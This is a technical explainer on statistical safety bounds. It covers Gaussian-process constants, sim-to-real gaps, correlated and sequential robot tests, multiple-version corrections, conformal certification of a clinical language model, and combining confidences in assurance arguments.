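Cheng and colleagues consider whether backup modules could make up for weak predictions. They accept that backups can help with sensors, which may fail independently, but not with predictions of human behaviour, because all the predictors are likely to miss a driver who swerves without warning. They propose dropping the assumption that people behave randomly and relying instead on rules of interaction, which they call contracts. For example, a driver who appears to yield to a merging car must not then speed up and hit it. The planner would treat such behaviour as impossible, so its guarantee would depend on people following the rules. This replaces an unknown miss rate with an unknown rate of rule-breaking, though people may find the second easier to observe and judge.

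### Smaller constants in Gaussian-process bounds

Theorists have proved bounds for Gaussian processes that do not require the unknown function to be random. A common form states that, with confidence 1−δ, the true value lies within β standard deviations of the prediction at every point and in every round of learning, where

β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

B limits how complicated the function can be, R describes the size of the noise, and γ measures how much the data could reveal about the function. If B is 2, R is 1 and γ is 10, β is 7.3 for δ = 0.05 and 8.0 for δ = 0.001.

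Margins of eight standard deviations leave a controller little room to learn, so practitioners often set β to 2 or 3 instead. In 2024 Christian Fiedler and colleagues pointed out that implementations of SafeOpt, a popular algorithm for tuning controllers safely, typically use such shortcuts, which invalidate its safety guarantee. Once a designer fixes β at 2, δ no longer appears in the calculation. The designer can't recover it from the normal distribution, because the errors in the theorem need not be normally distributed.

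The smaller constant may still be safe, since the proven one has to cover the worst function that B allows. A designer can check by comparing the predictions with fresh measurements. If none of 2,995 independent measurements falls outside the margin, the miss rate is at most 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, whatever the value of β. A tuning session of 200 rounds without a safety violation is much weaker evidence, because even if the rounds were independent, it would support only a bound of 1.5 percent per round.

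The proven constant is also less certain than it looks, because someone has to supply B, the upper limit on how complicated the function is. An engineer who doesn't know the function can only guess B, and if the guess is too low, the theorem doesn't apply.

### When the simulator differs from reality

A bound from simulated rollouts applies to the real robot only if the real robot fails no more often than the simulated one. Vincent and colleagues worked out how much confidence the bound loses when the real robot fails more often. Suppose the robot arm fails in 4 percent of simulated runs but 6 percent of real ones. The table gives the chance that the upper bound from a simulated test falls below the real failure rate.

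| Simulated rollouts | Stated confidence | Chance that the bound is false for the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 95 percent | 9 percent |
| 59 | 99.9 percent | 0 |
| 1,000 | 95 percent | 88 percent |
| 1,000 | 99.9 percent | 35 percent |
| 10,000 | 99.9 percent | nearly 100 percent |

More rollouts make the bound less reliable, because it approaches the simulator's failure rate of 4 percent. With 59 rollouts at 99.9 percent confidence, the bound is never below 11 percent, so the simulator's error doesn't matter. Vincent and colleagues call this a trade-off between precision and robustness. They advise against using a deliberately crude bound to protect against the error and recommend making an explicit allowance for it.

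One correction for testing in simulation assumes that the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α. The engineer computes the usual bound from the simulated rollouts and adds α. If α is 2 percentage points, the 95 percent bound after 59 simulated rollouts without a failure rises from just under 5 percent to about 7 percent. To get back to 5 percent, the engineer needs a simulated bound of 3 percent, which takes 99 rollouts without a failure.

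One test changed how much a simulated four-legged robot's starting position varied. Bounds with allowances of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points kept their stated confidence whenever the change in failure probability stayed within the allowance. In a similar test on a simulated running robot, confidence never fell by more than the theory predicted. Both tests used a second simulation in place of the real world, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how large α is for an actual robot.

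If α is 2 percentage points, no number of simulated rollouts can show that the real failure rate is below 2 percent. Engineers can easily reach high confidence in simulation, but that confidence is then about the simulator. Showing that the real rate is below 0.1 percent requires an α smaller than 0.1 percentage points, and few simulators of contact, friction or human behaviour are likely to be that accurate.

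Estimating α for a particular policy takes real rollouts, and those can bound the failure rate without the simulator. For example, after 149 hardware runs without a failure, engineers can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the arm fails at most 2 percent of the time. A simulator saves more work when they can take α from earlier policies that they ran both in simulation and on hardware, but they then have to argue that the new policy resembles the earlier ones.

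### Rollouts that fail together

The stated confidence can also be too high when the rollouts are real. Suppose a laboratory runs the arm ten times a day for six days. On 6 percent of days, someone knocks the camera out of line and every run that day fails. The arm fails in 6 percent of its runs overall, but it has a 69 percent chance (0.94^6) of passing all 60. If the runs were independent, the chance would be 2.4 percent. Because runs on the same day succeed or fail together, the laboratory has only six independent tests. It would need 59 days without a failure to support a 5 percent limit at 95 percent confidence.

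Weaker correlations between runs also matter. If the correlation between two runs on the same day is 0.1, the same arm has a 7.6 percent chance of recording no failures under a standard model of clustered failures, which is more than the 5 percent error rate the laboratory would claim. Resetting the scene between runs does not remove this correlation if the camera, lighting and operator stay the same. Spreading the runs over more days and more robots helps more than adding runs to the same afternoon.

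Faulty scoring has a similar effect. If the software that scores the runs misses one failure in five, a policy that fails 6 percent of the time appears to fail 4.8 percent of the time. Its chance of passing the 59-rollout test rises from 2.6 to 5.5 percent.

### Looking at the results before the test is over

A tester who extends an ordinary test after each failure will pass unsafe policies more often than the stated confidence allows. With unlimited extensions, a policy that fails 5 percent of the time is certain to eventually pass a test with a 5 percent failure limit.

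Sequential tests allow for this by keeping a running score. The score starts at 1. Suppose the tester hopes to show that a policy fails less than 5 percent of the time and expects it to fail about 1 percent of the time. The tester multiplies the score by

0.99 / 0.95 = 1.042 after each success, and 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2 after each failure.

If the policy fails 5 percent of the time, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2, which is 1 up to rounding. If it fails more often, the average is lower. An unsafe policy's score therefore does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ, however long the test runs. For 95 percent confidence, the tester can check the score after every rollout and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

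| Failures so far | Rollouts needed in a test planned for that number | Rollouts needed with a running score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 193 |

Being able to stop a test at any time requires 14 more rollouts if none fail and 40 more if three fail. At 99.9 percent confidence, a test with no failures takes 168 rollouts instead of 135. The extra rollouts seem worthwhile for hardware tests, where teams are often tempted to look early and nobody knows in advance how many runs will fail. Statisticians call methods that allow this anytime-valid. These methods still require that the chance of failure on each new rollout, given the earlier results, matches the claim under test, so they don't solve the problem of the misaligned camera.

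### Twenty versions of one policy

Developers usually test more than one policy. Suppose a team tests 20 versions, each at 95 percent confidence. If the tests are independent and each bound has exactly a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one bound is false is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. At 99.9 percent confidence per version, that chance is still 2 percent.

False bounds are most harmful when the team deploys the version with the best result. Vincent and colleagues give the example of 100 identical policies, each tested on its own set of rollouts. The lowest of the 100 bounds comes from the luckiest set, and it's much more likely than the others to be too low.

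Choosing the plan with the lowest bound can make that bound less reliable than its stated confidence. Researchers showed this with a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They prepared 20 plans, ran each one 30 times, computed an upper bound on its cost at 80 percent confidence and chose the plan with the lowest bound. Over 500 repetitions of this procedure, the chosen plan's bound was false more often than the 20 percent allowed. In the worst case, the confidence in the chosen plan's bound could fall to 0.8^20, about 1 percent.

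The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of versions. *CORE-RL* used it to cover nine noise settings. With 20 versions and an overall δ of 5 percent, each version gets a δ of 0.25 percent, and the zero-failure test for a 5 percent limit needs 117 rollouts instead of 59. If all 20 versions fail 6 percent of the time, the chance that at least one passes drops from 41 percent to 1.4 percent.

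When the tests are independent, the Šidák correction allows each version a slightly larger error rate, 1 − (1−δ)^(1/m) for m versions. In this example it also requires 117 rollouts. Vincent and colleagues used it for the robot hand, and the corrected bounds held as often as the stated confidence level required. If a team tests every version on the same random scenes, the results are not independent, and the team has to use Bonferroni.

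The correction has to count every version the team tested, including the ones it dropped. A buyer who sees one certificate can't tell whether 19 others failed, and so needs the full test record. The buyer could also run a new test on the chosen version alone. If the team chose that version before seeing any of the new results, an ordinary 95 percent test is valid and takes 59 rollouts without a failure.

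### Certifying a policy that keeps changing

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) combines a running score with a Bonferroni correction for language models that keep learning after deployment. Its main example is a hospital whose model answers clinical questions and receives weekly updates. Software checks each answer against rules, such as those on dosage, and the hospital's contract allows at most 5 percent of released answers to be flagged.

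The model gives each answer an uncertainty score, and the hospital releases only answers whose uncertainty is below a threshold. The method keeps a separate running score for each of 15 thresholds and uses the most permissive certified threshold. Because it tests 15 thresholds at once, each gets only a fifteenth of the allowed error rate. It reduces that share further to reserve some of the allowed error rate for later periods, after which it can restart the scores.

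Updates to the model don't break the guarantee as long as they happen between answers and use only past results. But the guarantee allows the share of flagged answers to exceed 5 percent by a margin that shrinks as the hospital releases more answers. It also assumes that answers with lower uncertainty are no more likely to be wrong. Khosravi and Huo report that their method was the only one of ten that kept its guarantee and still released answers in every test.

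The drawback is a slow start. With an overall error rate of 5 percent, each running score has to reach 493 instead of 20. The method raises its score in small steps, so by its formulas a threshold would need about 2,240 answers without a flag to reach 493, compared with 151 using the multipliers from the robot example.

The method would be harder to use on a robot arm, because nobody can observe whether a movement the arm didn't make would have broken a glass. The hospital's software can check answers that the hospital withholds, so those answers still provide evidence about the more permissive thresholds.

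### Doubt about the premises

Corrections for early looks and multiple versions restore the stated confidence only if the remaining assumptions hold. Suppose an engineer computes a bound from simulated rollouts with δ at 0.001, and thinks there is a 3 percent chance, called the assumption doubt, that the simulator is too inaccurate for the bound to apply. The bound can be false because the sample was lucky or because the simulator was wrong, so the chance that it is false is at most 0.1 + 3 = 3.1 percent. The engineer can therefore guarantee only 96.9 percent confidence.

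| Stated confidence | With 0.1 percent doubt | With 3 percent doubt | With 10 percent doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 94.9 percent | 92.0 percent | 85.0 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 99.8 percent | 96.9 percent | 89.9 percent |
| 99.9999 percent | 99.9 percent | 97.0 percent | 90.0 percent |

These are minimum values, since a bound from a wrong simulator can still be true by luck. They also combine two kinds of percentage, because δ describes a procedure and the doubt about the simulator is somebody's judgement. Before the test, their sum is an upper limit on the engineer's probability that the test will produce a false bound.

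Even a doubt of 3 percent takes a good record to justify. If a laboratory has moved 30 policies from its simulator to hardware without an unpleasant surprise, and started with no opinion about how often surprises happen, the probability of one on the next policy is 1/32, or 3.1 percent. Getting down to 0.1 percent would take 998 moves without one. In the *ROBOGATE* tests, a learned model did well in one simulator and always failed in another, which suggests that a doubt of 3 percent may be optimistic for learned policies.

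### How to combine doubts

A safety case usually depends on many claims. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a way to combine the confidence in each, meaning an assessor's probability that the claim is true. Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing safety cases as structured arguments, in which evidence supports small claims and small claims support larger ones.

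They used to recommend either multiplying the confidences or adding up the doubts. They no longer recommend these methods for general use, because both lower the overall confidence with every added claim, even one that strengthens the argument. For example, a second, independent test of the same policy would count as one more thing that could go wrong.

In a method published in December 2025, the calculation depends on how the claims support the conclusion. The example has three claims, with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 percent.

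| How the three claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nobody knows how they are related | Add the doubts | 55 percent |
| All are necessary, and each builds on the ones before | Multiply, using the confidence in each claim given the earlier ones | 76.1 percent |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk | Take the average, weighted by risk | 86.5 percent |
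| Each supports the whole conclusion, but their evidence overlaps completely | Take the highest | 90 percent |
| Each supports the whole conclusion independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7 percent |

Bloomfield and Rushby apply the second calculation to a plan for taking a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new attack. Someone has to detect the attack, revise the safety case and then remove the function. An earlier study had put the confidence in these steps at 48, 81 and 56 percent. The doubts add up to 115 percent, which leaves zero confidence in the plan. Multiplying the confidences gives 21.8 percent, which is exact because each estimate assumed that the earlier steps had worked.

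The new method does not raise confidence in the simulated bound. It treats a model's accuracy as a condition on the argument and multiplies by the confidence in that condition. This gives 0.999 × 0.97, or 96.9 percent, the same as adding the doubts. The two calculations give similar results whenever the doubts are small and every premise is necessary, so adding the doubts is still a sensible check for a safety bound.

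Independent evidence can raise the confidence further. Suppose a separate hardware test leaves a 5 percent doubt about the same claim. If the two lines of evidence share no weaknesses, the doubt falls from 3.1 percent to about 0.16 percent (3.1 percent of 5 percent). But both may depend on the same definition of failure or the same estimate of operating conditions. If their weaknesses overlap completely, the confidence stays at 96.9 percent.

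The method penalizes doubt about independence too heavily. In one example, Bloomfield and Rushby have 95 percent confidence in a claim from testing and 90 percent from a separate analysis of the code, which together give 99.5 percent if they are independent. They then multiply by a 90 percent confidence that the two are different enough and get 89.5 percent, which is less than testing alone provided. But if the two overlapped, the assessor would still have the 95 percent from testing. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 percent.

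Averaging carries the opposite risk. An assessor could assign 99.9 percent confidence to 19 claims and 50 percent to the accuracy of the simulator, and report an average of 97.4 percent. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA criticised earlier methods for hiding weak claims in this way. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that assessors should first check the logic of the argument and reject any claim they don't believe. That check would catch a claim at 50 percent but might miss one at 90 percent, so the assessor still has to notice that the other claims depend on the simulator and that averaging is therefore the wrong calculation.

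They also suggest estimating how bad things would be if the argument were wrong:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1−P) × (risk if it is wrong),

where P is the confidence in the argument. Suppose the simulated bound limits failures to 0.1 percent of runs, P is 96.9 percent, and the arm would fail in 5 percent of runs if the bound were false. The overall chance of failure on the next run is then about 0.25 percent. Raising the stated confidence from 99.9 to 99.9999 percent barely changes this figure, but reducing the doubt about the simulator from 3 to 1 percent brings it down to 0.15 percent.
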